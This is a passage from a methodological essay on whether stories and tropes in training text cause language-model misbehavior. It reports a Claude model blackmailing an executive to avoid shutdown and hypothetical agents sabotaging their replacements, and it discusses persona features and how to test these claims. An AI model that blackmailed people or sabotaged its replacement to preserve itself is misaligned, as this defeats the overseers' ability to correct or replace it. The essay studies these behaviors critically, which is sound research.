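The researchers tested part of this by putting the instruction not to do something in the user's first message, earlier than it ever came in the stories and before the Assistant had said anything that could resemble a helper's lines. The models still favored the helpful character's animal, though they mentioned either animal less often than in longer conversations. So the habit can appear without several helpful replies earlier in the conversation.

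They also fine-tuned a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which has no Assistant of its own, and tested it with sample dialogues featuring either a helpful assistant or Fred, a grumpy friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant favored the helpful character's animal in all five comparisons. Fred favored the animals of the dismissive and sarcastic characters, as the affinity account implies. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on a developer having already trained an Assistant. It doesn't rule out matching by style, because the sample dialogues are written in each persona's style. When the researchers put the instruction in the first message, the base model mentioned the relevant animal less than 10 percent of the time in every comparison, too rarely to be informative.

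One result favors an explanation based on style over one based on character. The researchers expected a persona to take on more of a character's habits as it came to resemble that character. They wrote stories about a helper who is sarcastic, uses numbered lists and ends every reply with a sentence in French, then used system prompts to give the model these features one at a time. As predicted, this helper's habit gradually replaced the ordinary helper's. But it already dominated when the model used lists and French and was still perfectly polite. Lists and a French sentence are features of writing style, so in this case the model may have matched the text without inferring what sort of person wrote it.

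The strongest evidence for something deeper than writing style comes from stories that were identical except for the names of universities. The helper might have a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State mug, but these items didn't affect the events. After training, GPT-4.1 took on the habit of helpers from elite universities 49.6 percent of the time and the habit of helpers from other universities 21.7 percent of the time. Writing style can't explain this gap, because the researchers inserted the names only after writing the stories.

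Conclusions about the Assistant are harder to draw from the gap. The researchers infer that the model represents the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities, perhaps because it is an expert on many subjects. If the gap had favored the other universities, someone could have explained it by noting that the Assistant serves the general public and is patient with beginners. The experiment is good evidence that a character's background matters, but the explanation for the gap's direction came after the result.

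These findings also complicate PSM, because a story about two people in an office is not direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and probably no familiar character responds to a prohibition by discussing bees. A defender of PSM could reply that the model learned a fact about helpful people in general and applied it to the Assistant as one of them. This reply seems reasonable, but it extends the rule Marks and colleagues proposed, which considers only what sort of character would give the Assistant's reply.

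In preliminary experiments, the researchers also tried stories about AI characters, which didn't influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people did. If that result holds up, it would count against explanations that blame fiction about AI in particular, because a ruthless human adviser in a novel might influence the Assistant as much as a ruthless machine.

### Anthropic's stories about good AI

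The best-known claim about fiction and AI behavior concerns the email scenario in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive. Anthropic attributed such behavior primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Headlines such as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) changed "internet text" to "stories". In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical post behind the claim, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

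Anthropic has reasonable evidence that the behavior came from pretraining and not from rewards in post-training. The public version of *Teaching Claude why* describes putting a smaller model through a reduced version of Anthropic's post-training. Misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off, but it should have risen if the rewards had encouraged it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model was falling back on what it had learned before post-training.

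But pretraining text also contains crime novels, news reports about real blackmailers and research papers about AI that resists shutdown. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues that estimated which training documents most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents was about a human struggling to survive in a desert.

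To test their explanation, Kutasov and colleagues generated fictional stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat examples, which significantly reduced misbehavior in scenarios like the one with the affair. Training on a larger set that combined stories with other documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

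The second result can't show how much the stories contributed, because the researchers added the other documents at the same time. Another comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of stories. When the researchers supplemented their existing documents with about 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, rates of misbehavior were 1.3 to 3 times lower than with the existing documents alone.

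The direction fits the hypothesis, but several controls are missing from the main account of these experiments:

- The baseline for the 14 million tokens skipped the story training entirely. A fairer comparison would use equally many stories without any AI in them, such as stories about gardeners.
- The researchers didn't remove science fiction from the training data or add more stories about evil AI, so they didn't vary the supposed cause.
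- They don't know which feature of the stories matters. They think the emphasis on psychological health is important, but say that any stories about kind, ethical AI might be enough.

Even with a better baseline, the success of Anthropic's stories would do little to show whether science fiction caused the blackmail. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about good AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 31 to 4 percent in a model trained on very little text about AI, with most of the bad examples already removed. We should therefore expect Anthropic's stories to help whether or not science fiction was the cause.

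The perfect scores of Anthropic's later models don't isolate the effect of stories. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5, the first of these models, on scenarios built much like the evaluation, and from Claude Opus 4.5 onward it changed several parts of its training at once.

### Characters without plots

All three projects change what a model reads about characters or AI systems. None trains a model on plot structure alone, so they don't show whether models learn to follow story arcs. *Story Imprinting* says that its stories "lack a clear plot". In the documents by Tice and colleagues, an AI often considers a bad action and then rejects it. This is a kind of plot, but changing the ending also changes what sort of AI the document describes.

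The helper who turns on an insulting client comes closest to a reversal. But the insult gives the helper a motive, and the models learned to turn on the client only after an insult. The researchers also placed the insult at a random point in each conversation, so the models couldn't have learned that betrayals come near the end.

A small change to this design would test the effect of plot. An experimenter could remove the insult and have the helper start giving harmful advice without warning, always in the eighth of ten exchanges. A second model would be trained on stories with the same amount of harmful advice from the same kind of helper, but starting at a random point. If models learn story arcs, the first model should give polite users good advice early in a long conversation and harmful advice late in it, while the second should show no such pattern. Testing the first model in conversations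 twice as long could show whether it had learned to switch near the end or at the eighth exchange.

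## Deciding which trope applies before seeing the output

If the only evidence that an AI agent was in a rebellious servant story is that it rebelled, the story can't explain the rebellion. Someone has to identify the trope from other evidence. Readers could identify it from the part of the transcript before the agent acts. A base model could predict how the transcript will continue, or researchers could look inside the network for signs of a particular kind of story.

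### Readers who haven't seen the ending

An experimenter would cut off each transcript just before the agent acts and give it to coders (people or language models) with a fixed list of defined tropes. Each coder would independently choose the tropes that apply. The experimenter would then check whether the agent rebelled more often in the transcripts labeled as rebellious servant stories.

Deciding in advance which trope applies works only if coders can recognize tropes reliably. In *Situation and Behavior Understanding by Trope Detection on Films*, Chang, Su and colleagues (2021) collected 5,623 film synopses and looked up which of 95 common tropes TV Tropes lists for each film. People then read 40 of the synopses and judged ten possible tropes for each. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of a person's chosen tropes that TV Tropes also lists) with recall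 (the share of the listed tropes that the person chose). People scored 50 out of 100 when only tropes with clear evidence in the synopsis counted, and 65 when tropes that the synopsis merely made conceivable counted too. The researchers' program scored 27 on the same sample.

Precision rose from 56 to 66 percent under the looser standard, even though loosening a standard usually produces more false matches. People can evidently sense some tropes that aren't explicit in a text.

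These coders had an advantage over coders in a blind test because the synopses included the endings. Many tropes can't be identified without the ending. A character who loves the city makes a Heroic Sacrifice only if he dies saving it, and a gun on the wall is Chekhov's gun only if somebody later fires it. For a blind test, the experimenter would have to describe such tropes by their setups, for instance "a servant with a grievance and an opportunity to act on it".

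Early language models did much worse than people on the same films. In *Unveiling Narrative Reasoning Limits of Large Language Models*, Su, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 scored 15 when it picked from all 95 tropes at once and 27 when asked about one trope at a time. It did best on Downer Ending, a trope that a coder who hasn't seen the output could never use. Llama 2 found 98 percent of the listed tropes because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Only 8 percent of its "yes" answers were right, about the same as random guessing.

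Su and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 would report a trope when a synopsis contained only fragments of it. The trope Big Bad requires a villain who drives the story, so they inserted passages that showed a villain, but not one driving the story, into 30 other synopses. GPT-4 wrongly reported the trope 73 percent of the time. For Kick the Dog, in which a character is cruel for no gain, the rate was 80 percent, and it rose to 97 percent when they asked it to reason step by step. Even when GPT-4 correctly identified a trope, its reasoning was unsound in 13 of 30 cases. If a model with this tendency were used to code transcripts, it would probably find a villain in any transcript that mentions a threat.

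Current models are much more capable, but a 2026 survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, still describes the correlation between human and automatic labels as typically low to moderate. Some automatic coding also skips the harder task of deciding which tropes are present. In *Narrative Structure in Tropes* (2026), language models received the tropes already listed for each episode of the sitcom *Friends* and only had to find the matching dialogue.

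Human coders often disagree even about simpler questions. Researchers measure agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *ARGUS* (2026), trained students deciding whether an online comment told a story reached only 0.40. In *Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese* (2026), coders labeling the parts of spoken stories, such as the opening summary and the complication, reached about 0.40 to 0.45, even with detailed guidelines and decision charts.

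Some of this disagreement arises even when coders are careful. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) reviewed conflicting labels and found that coders had often formed different but valid readings of the same story. *ARGUS* sorted its students into two like-minded groups, which raised agreement to 0.50 and 0.61 within the groups, and concluded that the groups had stable differences in perspective. Grouping people by how much they agree will itself raise agreement within groups to some extent, but stable differences would matter here because believers and skeptics about tropes may also read transcripts differently. A study could recruit coders from both camps and report their labels separately.

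Unreliable coding can hide a real effect. Suppose that agents sabotage their replacements in 60 percent of rebellious servant stories and 20 percent of other stories. If there are equally many of each and coders mislabel a quarter of both kinds, the rates become:

- Labeled as rebellious servant: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 percent
- Labeled as something else: 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30 percent

The mistakes cut the difference from 40 points to 20. If the experimenter found no difference, a defender of the trope explanation could blame the coders, unless someone had already shown that they were reliable.

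Coders may also recognize a famous scenario and already know what the model did. Someone who has read about Claude blackmailing an executive, for example, can't label that scenario blind. Even perfect labels show only which tropes human readers recognize, and those may not be what influences the model.

### Letting a base model finish the story

Researchers can also measure where a transcript is heading without naming a trope at all, by having a base model continue it. The procedure is:

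1. Cut the transcript just before the assistant's decision.
2. Have a base model continue it many times, say 200.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the assistant's behavior sort the continuations by ending, using written rules.
4. Run the assistant on the same transcript and compare how often each ending occurs.

The share of continuations with each ending is the story's prediction for the assistant. One transcript isn't enough, because post-training may make all misbehavior rarer without removing the story's influence. It is more informative to check whether the assistant misbehaves more on the transcripts where the base model predicts more misbehavior. Here is an example with invented rates of sabotage:

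| Version of the transcript | Base model | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Office drama | 50% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Office comedy | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Technical log | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |

Both assistants sabotage their replacements 10 percent of the time on average. But Assistant A's rate is always a quarter of the base model's, as it would be if post-training had weakened the story's influence, while Assistant B's rate is the same in every version. An experimenter could estimate the ratio between Assistant A's rate and the base model's from three of the versions and use it to predict Assistant A's rate in the fourth.

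Tice and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether this works. They trained models on six mixtures of text about AI, and the models' rates of bad choices before and after post-training had a correlation of about 0.90, so a base model's answers were a fairly good guide to the finished model's. But there were only six models, and the test used multiple-choice questions. The model given text about bad AI throughout training was also an exception, with the second-highest rate before post-training and the fourth-highest after it.

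In the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, the base model was a poor guide to the finished model because it showed little of the same bias. Such a mismatch is also useful because it points to something that post-training added.

A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so getting it to continue the right text takes some care. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue from a situation such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet. They used 20 situations and five wordings of the description for each trait, and another model scored the continuations for the trait and for coherence. They were studying the model's internal activity, but the same procedure can measure the share of continuations in which Alex behaves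 badly.

They also found that different methods of eliciting a trait brought out different facets of it. The shares of endings will probably depend on wording too. If five reasonable wordings of the server story gave sabotage rates of 35, 50, 60, 75 and 80 percent, the average would be 60 percent. Someone who had seen the assistant's behavior could choose the wording that best matched it, so the experimenter has to fix the wordings before seeing that behavior and report all of them.

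The same problem affects any text placed before the transcript. Marks and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers got a base model to act as an assistant by starting its prompt with fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant. Adding those conversations to the server story would probably lower the rate of sabotage, because the model would predict a helpful character. Without them, it might not write the agent as a modern AI assistant at all. Either choice is defensible, but they measure different predictions.

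A more serious difficulty is that a recent base model's training data may include text about earlier assistants. Marks and colleagues write that information about previous chatbots appears to influence the personas of current ones. The training data of a 2026 base model probably includes reports of Claude's blackmail, so the model might predict blackmail because real models have done it rather than because it happens in thrillers. If the new assistant then blackmails someone, the correct prediction is little evidence about the influence of fiction.

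An older base model, trained on text from before these reports, would avoid this. If it predicts blackmail as often as the recent one, the reports can't be the main reason. But a weaker model may lose track of a long inbox, so a low rate would be hard to interpret. Researchers could also replace the AI agent with a human assistant who is about to lose his job. The base model's prediction would then depend much less on what it has read about AI, though it could still come from news about real blackmailers as well as from novels.

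### Looking for the story inside the network

Researchers could identify a stock character before a language model answers by reading the model's internal activity. The model computes a long list of numbers for each token, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder can split this activity into features, each of which is active on only a small share of texts. Marks and colleagues describe a study in which features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and to characters in video games, were often active in conversations between users and an assistant.

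The most direct study of stories is *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers looked for components of three small models that respond to how story-like a text is, which they defined as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another, and how vividly the text builds a world. They selected components whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with these ratings on 13,530 short texts rated by a language model, then tested them on 394 other texts rated by people.

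The researchers tested this by ablation, which means switching components off to see what changes. All three models became worse at predicting text without the selected features, and the drop in accuracy was larger for more story-like text. The correlation between story-likeness and the drop in accuracy was 0.83 to 0.86, compared with close to zero when the researchers switched off the same number of random features.

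Ablation also changed what the models wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama 3.1 normally described a rider who swerved to avoid a car and fell off. With the features most closely tied to characters switched off, it explained that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience". When all the selected features were switched off, Llama's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short English story was 6 percentage points lower than under random ablation, but there was no clear difference in its answers about elementary science.

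This is good evidence that these models have internal components that matter particularly for stories. But the components indicate how story-like a text is, not which trope it contains, so the same ones could be active for a story about a loyal servant and a story about a rebellious one.

A researcher could switch off such features while a model reads the blackmail inbox. Less blackmail would support the view that the model was following a plot, but the features also track who is doing what and in what order, which a model needs to know to blackmail anyone for any reason. The researcher would therefore have to show that, with the features off, the model could still do harmless tasks that need the same information, such as working out from the inbox who has to approve the shutdown.

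Other research has looked for particular kinds of character. Marks and colleagues describe work on GPT-4o by Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), a different Wang, who compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning had made it broadly misaligned. The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment, which they called "toxic persona", was active in ordinary training text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising its activity made the model behave worse, and lowering it made the model behave better.

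Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used persona vectors. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it shows a trait, such as evil, and when it shows the opposite. Adding the vector to the model's activity makes the model show the trait. Researchers choose the trait before calculating the vector, so they can't invent the name after seeing what the vector does.

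Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors for four traits through the training of an open model, OLMo 3. They could extract the first vectors after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and these could still bring out the traits in the finished assistant. They found similar results in a second model. These results fit PSM's claim that post-training selects from characters the model already has, and would be surprising if post-training built the Assistant's traits from scratch.

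The early vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score close to 0. Evil had nearly reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. All four are traits rather than tropes, so a high reading for evil before a decision might predict that the assistant will do harm, but it wouldn't distinguish a story about betrayal from one about revenge.

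### Naming a feature after seeing what it does

A sparse autoencoder finds features without naming them. A person or another language model usually describes what the texts that most activate a feature have in common. This can repeat the original problem with tropes. If a feature is active on villains' speeches, angry reviews and threats reported in court, one person might call it "villain", another "hostility" and a third "threats". Any of these would seem to fit if the model then blackmailed someone.

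There are also far more features than tropes. Liu and colleagues selected 2,529 features in one model, Gemma 2, which were only 0.6 percent of the total, implying more than 400,000 features. Someone who searches them after seeing a strange output is very likely to find an active one with a sinister name that seems to fit.

The names can also be uninformative. Many of the features that Liu and colleagues found had automatically generated descriptions such as "punctuation marks and sentence endings", and features tied most closely to characters, events and worlds had nearly identical descriptions. The researchers' classifiers, given only the description, scored between 0.47 and 0.58 at predicting which of the three a feature was tied to, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Sorting the features by measured activity didn't separate the three cleanly either. Switching off the "character" features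 disrupted the order of events more than switching off the "event" features did.

A feature's name can be tested when it implies how the feature will respond to texts that nobody used to choose the name. If the toxic persona feature represents villains, it should respond more to a charming villain who never says anything rude than to a rude but honest film critic. If it represents abusive language, it should respond more to the critic. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a name that failed such a test. Researchers had trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones, using only affirmative statements. The classifier stopped working on statements containing "not", so it had not learned to detect truth in general.

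Marks and colleagues raise another problem with their own evidence, which better naming wouldn't solve. Features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it develops in post-training, in which case researchers would find mostly the older ones. Suppose a behavior depends on 50 old features and 50 new ones, and researchers can interpret 80 percent of the old but only 20 percent of the new. They would identify 40 old features and 10 new ones, and might conclude that the behavior comes mostly from characters in the training text.

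To check for this, researchers can switch off every feature they can name and measure how much of the behavior remains. If an assistant still sabotages its replacement half as often as before, the named features account for at most part of the sabotage, however well their names fit.

### Severe tests of behavior

Friedman and Duede argue that internal readings alone are too coarse to rule out rival explanations. Their example is belief and acceptance. A lawyer may act on the assumption that a client is innocent without believing it, and either state would guide what the lawyer says in court. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence, while what someone merely accepts can change with the practical stakes. Reading a model's activity in one situation wouldn't show the difference.

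They therefore call for severe tests of behavior, in Mayo's sense, across many contexts. Researchers can vary the prompt, the model's tools, the earlier conversation and the training. If a villain trope explains sabotage, a "villain" feature's activity before the agent acts should predict sabotage in new transcripts, including ones where the agent has no reason to protect itself. If the feature predicts sabotage only when the agent is under threat, it may represent the threat rather than villainy.

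Friedman and Duede want researchers to keep using internal readings, and one of their examples shows why both internal and behavioral evidence are needed. They cite a finding by Sui and colleagues that false answers from language models tend to be more story-like than accurate ones, and suggest that people could use story-like writing as a warning sign. If story-like processing causes the false answers, switching off the features that Liu and colleagues found should make models favor true ones. On one test, this raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points more than random ablation did. On another it had no clear effect, and on a third Gemma became 2 points worse. These tests measured which of several fixed answers a model preferred, so the effect on its own writing might be different. Story-like writing may still be a useful warning sign, but its correlation with false answers is weak evidence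 that storytelling causes them.

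## How to write a trope prediction that can fail

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, argue that language models absorb storytelling habits from the human writing they learn from. These habits include stock roles, such as the hero, the antagonist and the underdog, and arcs in which tension builds and then resolves. Rigby and colleagues expect the habits to grow stronger as a conversation gets longer and to pull the model away from what the user wanted. They review other people's research and run no experiment. But unlike most people who explain models by stories, they list three results, any one of which would refute them:

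- A classifier that scores the model's turns for stock roles finds no steady increase as conversations get longer.
- Directions in the model's internal activity for traits such as "subversion" or "narrative tension" show no systematic growth over a conversation.
- Users in long conversations are no more likely to be diverted from their original goal than users in short ones.

Any of these could happen, so the hypothesis is falsifiable. The predictions may not be risky tests, though, because models and users both change over long conversations for reasons unrelated to stories.

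### Drift without a story

Rigby and colleagues predict that stock roles will increase monotonically, meaning they will never decrease. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured drift differently, by comparing open models' next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, its example of a model that keeps to the user's goal. The difference didn't keep growing but hovered around a level that varied by model, and reminding the model of the goal usually reduced the difference. The conversations were short, only eight turns in one task. But if stock roles also rose for a few turns and then leveled off, it's unclear whether Rigby and colleagues would count that as a refutation.

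If the scores did keep rising, stories might not be the reason. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns. Each model moved toward its own characteristic way of writing, whatever the topic, even when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". Ko and Geiping also describe an Anthropic finding that two copies of Claude Opus 4, talking to each other, went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols in over 90 percent of conversations. A classifier could easily score that as a story reaching its resolution. A simpler explanation is that each copy responded with a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone.

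The prediction about "narrative tension" is riskier. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports that models writing fiction resolve uncertainty too early and struggle to sustain tension, so it would be surprising if tension built up over a long conversation about tax returns.

The prediction about "subversion" is easier to satisfy. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates the default Assistant from other characters. "Subversive" and "dramatic" are among the traits furthest from the Assistant, so a model that drifts away from the Assistant for any reason will probably look more subversive. The models drifted most when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. They drifted only slightly when helping with code or writing, even though we might expect storytelling habits to be strong in writing. The user's latest message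 explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where a reply fell along this direction. An experimenter could therefore end short and long conversations with the same message. If length still made a difference, changes in what users say couldn't explain it.

Ordinary work can also change how a model presents itself. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models real coding sessions and asked them unrelated questions, such as what their favorite programming language was. After a session, many models named a favorite instead of saying that they had no preferences. In the larger of two analyses, this change was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real session. If a plot had caused the change, shuffling should have weakened it, because a plot depends on the order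 of events. The researchers didn't measure subversion, but their result shows why an experimenter should include shuffled conversations.

A better prediction would cover a case where the story account and ordinary drift imply different outcomes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the idea that a model's opening instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that characters assigned to a model gradually fade toward its ordinary manner. An experimenter could assign a model the role of antagonist and run the conversation for 20 turns. The story account implies that the model should become more antagonistic, while fading implies that it should become less so.

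### Goals that users abandon anyway

The prediction about users is the least risky. In a study of programmers, *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), only 38 percent of conversations in the control group kept to the user's stated intention throughout. When users departed from it, they usually did so in their second prompt. Longer conversations also give people more chances to change their minds. With a 5 percent chance on each turn, the share who have changed their goal would be:

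- After 3 turns: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent
- After 20 turns: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Rigby and colleagues would need to show that the *model* diverted the user and did so in the way a story would. They propose comparing sessions of 1 to 5, 6 to 15 and 16 or more turns, while controlling for topic, the user's expertise and the model version. But people who choose to continue for 20 turns may differ from those who stop after three, even on the same topic. Randomly assigning conversation lengths would avoid this problem.

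None of the three predictions includes an effect size. With enough conversations, a rise in antagonist scores from 10.0 to 10.3 percent would be statistically detectable, and the hypothesis would survive. If scores did not rise, someone could still attribute that to post-training, which Rigby and colleagues acknowledge reshapes a model so thoroughly that its effects are hard to separate from those of stories. An experimenter could address this by running the same conversations on the base model and stating beforehand what each model should do.

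Rigby and colleagues make a better prediction, that fine-tuning a model on texts with classic story arcs will change its behavior on unrelated tasks more than fine-tuning on equally long texts without such arcs. The test has a control group, and ordinary drift in conversations gives no reason to expect this result. They write that success would strongly support their view, but they don't say that failure would count against it or list failure among the refuting results.

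### Villains who support either account

Rigby and colleagues also show how an account can absorb a result that other researchers explain differently. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked chatbots to play 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model scored how well they stayed in character:

| Type of character | Average score | Share of the full collection |
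|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a battle of wits between two scheming villains into a shouting match. Rigby and colleagues reply that safety training is a product of human writing, in which kind characters are more common. In their view, models play villains badly because they have learned the usual patterns of stories.

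If the models had played villains well, that would also have fitted their hypothesis, because the antagonist is one of the stock roles they expect models to absorb. Their hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why the models played egoists much worse than paragons, since egoists are slightly more common in the collection that Yi and colleagues drew on. That collection may not resemble the models' training text, but if frequency is the explanation, someone needs to measure how often each role appears in that text.

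Yi and colleagues haven't isolated the effect of safety training either, because they tested finished chatbots. Testing base models would help. If safety training is the cause, base models should play villains about as well as heroes, but if the cause is that villains are rare in human writing, base models should also play villains worse.

### A prediction written out in full

Here is how someone might write a prediction about the invented server agent that faces replacement:

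| Part of the prediction | What the experimenter writes down |
|---|---|
| Trope | The rebellious servant |
| Trigger | A thriller-style account of the agent's six years of unthanked service and its coming replacement |
| Outcome | The agent disables or damages the new system |
| Outcomes ruled out | Equal sabotage in both versions, a much smaller gap than predicted, or more sabotage in the plain version |
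| Matched control | The same facts in the same order and at about the same length, written as a maintenance log |
| Size of effect | At least 15 percentage points more sabotage in the story version |
| Rival's forecast | A gap of less than 5 points in either direction, because the agent has the same goal and opportunities in both versions |
| Blind coding | Two people apply a written definition of sabotage without knowing which version the agent read |
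| Reversed-outcome check | Readers see the setup with sabotage or with cooperation, and rate how well the trope fits |
| Public record | All of the above, with the prompts and analysis plan, posted before the first run |

Readers or a base model have to identify the trope from the setup alone. If they don't recognize it in the story version, or recognize it just as often in the maintenance log, the experimenter should rewrite the prompts before running the agent. After the run, the experimenter can't excuse a failed prediction by saying the story wasn't vivid enough.

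The control has to differ from the story only in how it tells the facts. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. A model played text games narrated in different voices, with 60 games in each of five conditions. The researchers predicted that a heroic voice would rank above no added voice, followed by an "incident" style and then a mundane one. The voices gave indistinguishable results, and the researchers reported the prediction as falsified. They also expected the heroic voice to produce the most games flagged for fidelity problems, but it had 29 and the mundane voice had 35.

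After seeing the results, the researchers suspected that having any instruction about voice mattered, regardless of which voice. They left this idea for a later experiment, which would add equally structured text that doesn't mention voice. Without such a control, someone comparing a thriller with a bare prompt might mistake the effect of extra text for the effect of a story. Ding and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that, on a set of formatting tasks, a short reminder meant to restore the Assistant's usual manner worked no better than a placebo of the same structure that didn't mention the Assistant's identity.

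If a prediction states a size and a margin, readers can tell how far off the result can be before the prediction fails. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) predicts a tipping point in a network of language models at 0.435, give or take 0.03. For another experiment, it states in advance what each of three hypotheses would imply. Predictions of no effect need a margin too. Ding and colleagues measured change on a four-point scale when a coding tool summarized a long session, and decided that a change of less than 0.08 points would not be meaningful. The average change was −0.03, within that margin.

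Blind coding prevents coders from seeing sabotage where they expect it. In the server test, the coders should read only the commands that the agent ran, because its prose might reveal whether it had read a thriller or a log. Blind coders can still disagree, so the experimenter should report each one's results. Ding and colleagues used a language model as their main judge, and its scores showed that coding sessions changed another model's manner by 0.165 points on average. Scores from judges in five model families differed even on the direction of the average change.

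The coding rules also have to cover answers that are neither sabotage nor cooperation, such as refusals. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated classic psychology experiments on language models and at first recorded many refusals as unreadable answers, because the program searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. After Bose fixed this, the model's refusal rate was 24 percent in one condition, compared with about 2 percent when it had a one-sentence personality description. If refusals were that uneven in the server test, leaving them out could create or hide a difference in sabotage rates. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance whether refusals stay in the total.

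The reversed-outcome check belongs before the main run. If the trope fits cooperation just as well as sabotage, more sabotage in the story version would still show that the way the scenario was told affected the model's behavior, but the experimenter couldn't count the result as support for that particular trope.

### Keeping a record that others can check

Posting a prediction on a public registry shows both what it was and when the experimenter made it. Researchers often use a hash instead, which is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. Ding and colleagues published hashes for 15 planning documents and note that a hash shows that a document is unaltered but not when someone wrote it. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* acknowledges that it relies on timestamps and hashes in the researchers'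 own records. Wang and colleagues provide even less for their prediction about the cooking game.

A good record also states what the experimenter will conclude if the prediction fails. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) wrote replacement text for each possible failure before scoring its final data. Nine of its 13 outcomes came out exactly as specified. *Not One Belief* (2026) reported two failed predictions and labeled nearly everything else in the paper as exploratory. The first was that models would express more confidence after someone argued for a wrong answer, but confidence fell. The second was that a reading of internal activity would predict correct answers better than the model's stated confidence, but the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

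Researchers can change a plan if they have a good reason and readers can see the change. Bose had planned to combine each experiment's results into one score, but after seeing the results, decided that a single score would hide important differences and dropped it. Bose published the original plan so readers can judge that decision.

### Two hundred runs of each version

With 200 runs of each version, suppose the agent sabotages the new system in 60 story runs and 30 plain runs. The rates are 30 and 15 percent, a gap of 15 points. The 95 percent interval, a range that would contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments, is:

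0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.08

So the true gap is probably between 7 and 23 points. The experimenter has to decide beforehand how to apply the prediction to such a range. A sensible rule is that the prediction fails if the whole interval lies below 15 points. With 30 cases of sabotage in the plain version, some possible results are:

| Sabotage in the story version | Gap | 95% interval | Prediction of at least 15 points |
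|---|---|---|---|
| 34 of 200 | 2 points | −5 to 9 | Fails |
| 46 of 200 | 8 points | 0 to 16 | Barely survives |
| 60 of 200 | 15 points | 7 to 23 | Consistent with the result |
| 80 of 200 | 25 points | 17 to 33 | Strongly supported |

A measured gap of exactly 15 points doesn't show that the true gap is at least 15, because the true gap could easily be 10. The agent would have to sabotage the new system in at least 77 story runs for the whole interval to lie above 15.

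The prediction would very likely fail if stories made no difference. If the true rate were 15 percent in both versions, it would pass only about 1 percent of the time. The prediction is much less risky if stories have a small effect. If the true gap were 5 points, it would pass about a quarter of the time. With 800 runs of each version, a 5-point gap would let it pass less than once in 1,000 experiments.

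When the story prediction fails, the rival doesn't automatically succeed. The rival in the table predicted a gap of less than 5 points, but an interval from −5 to 9 includes larger gaps. If the gap stayed at 2 points, the experimenter would need about 1,150 runs of each version to get an interval from −1 to 5.

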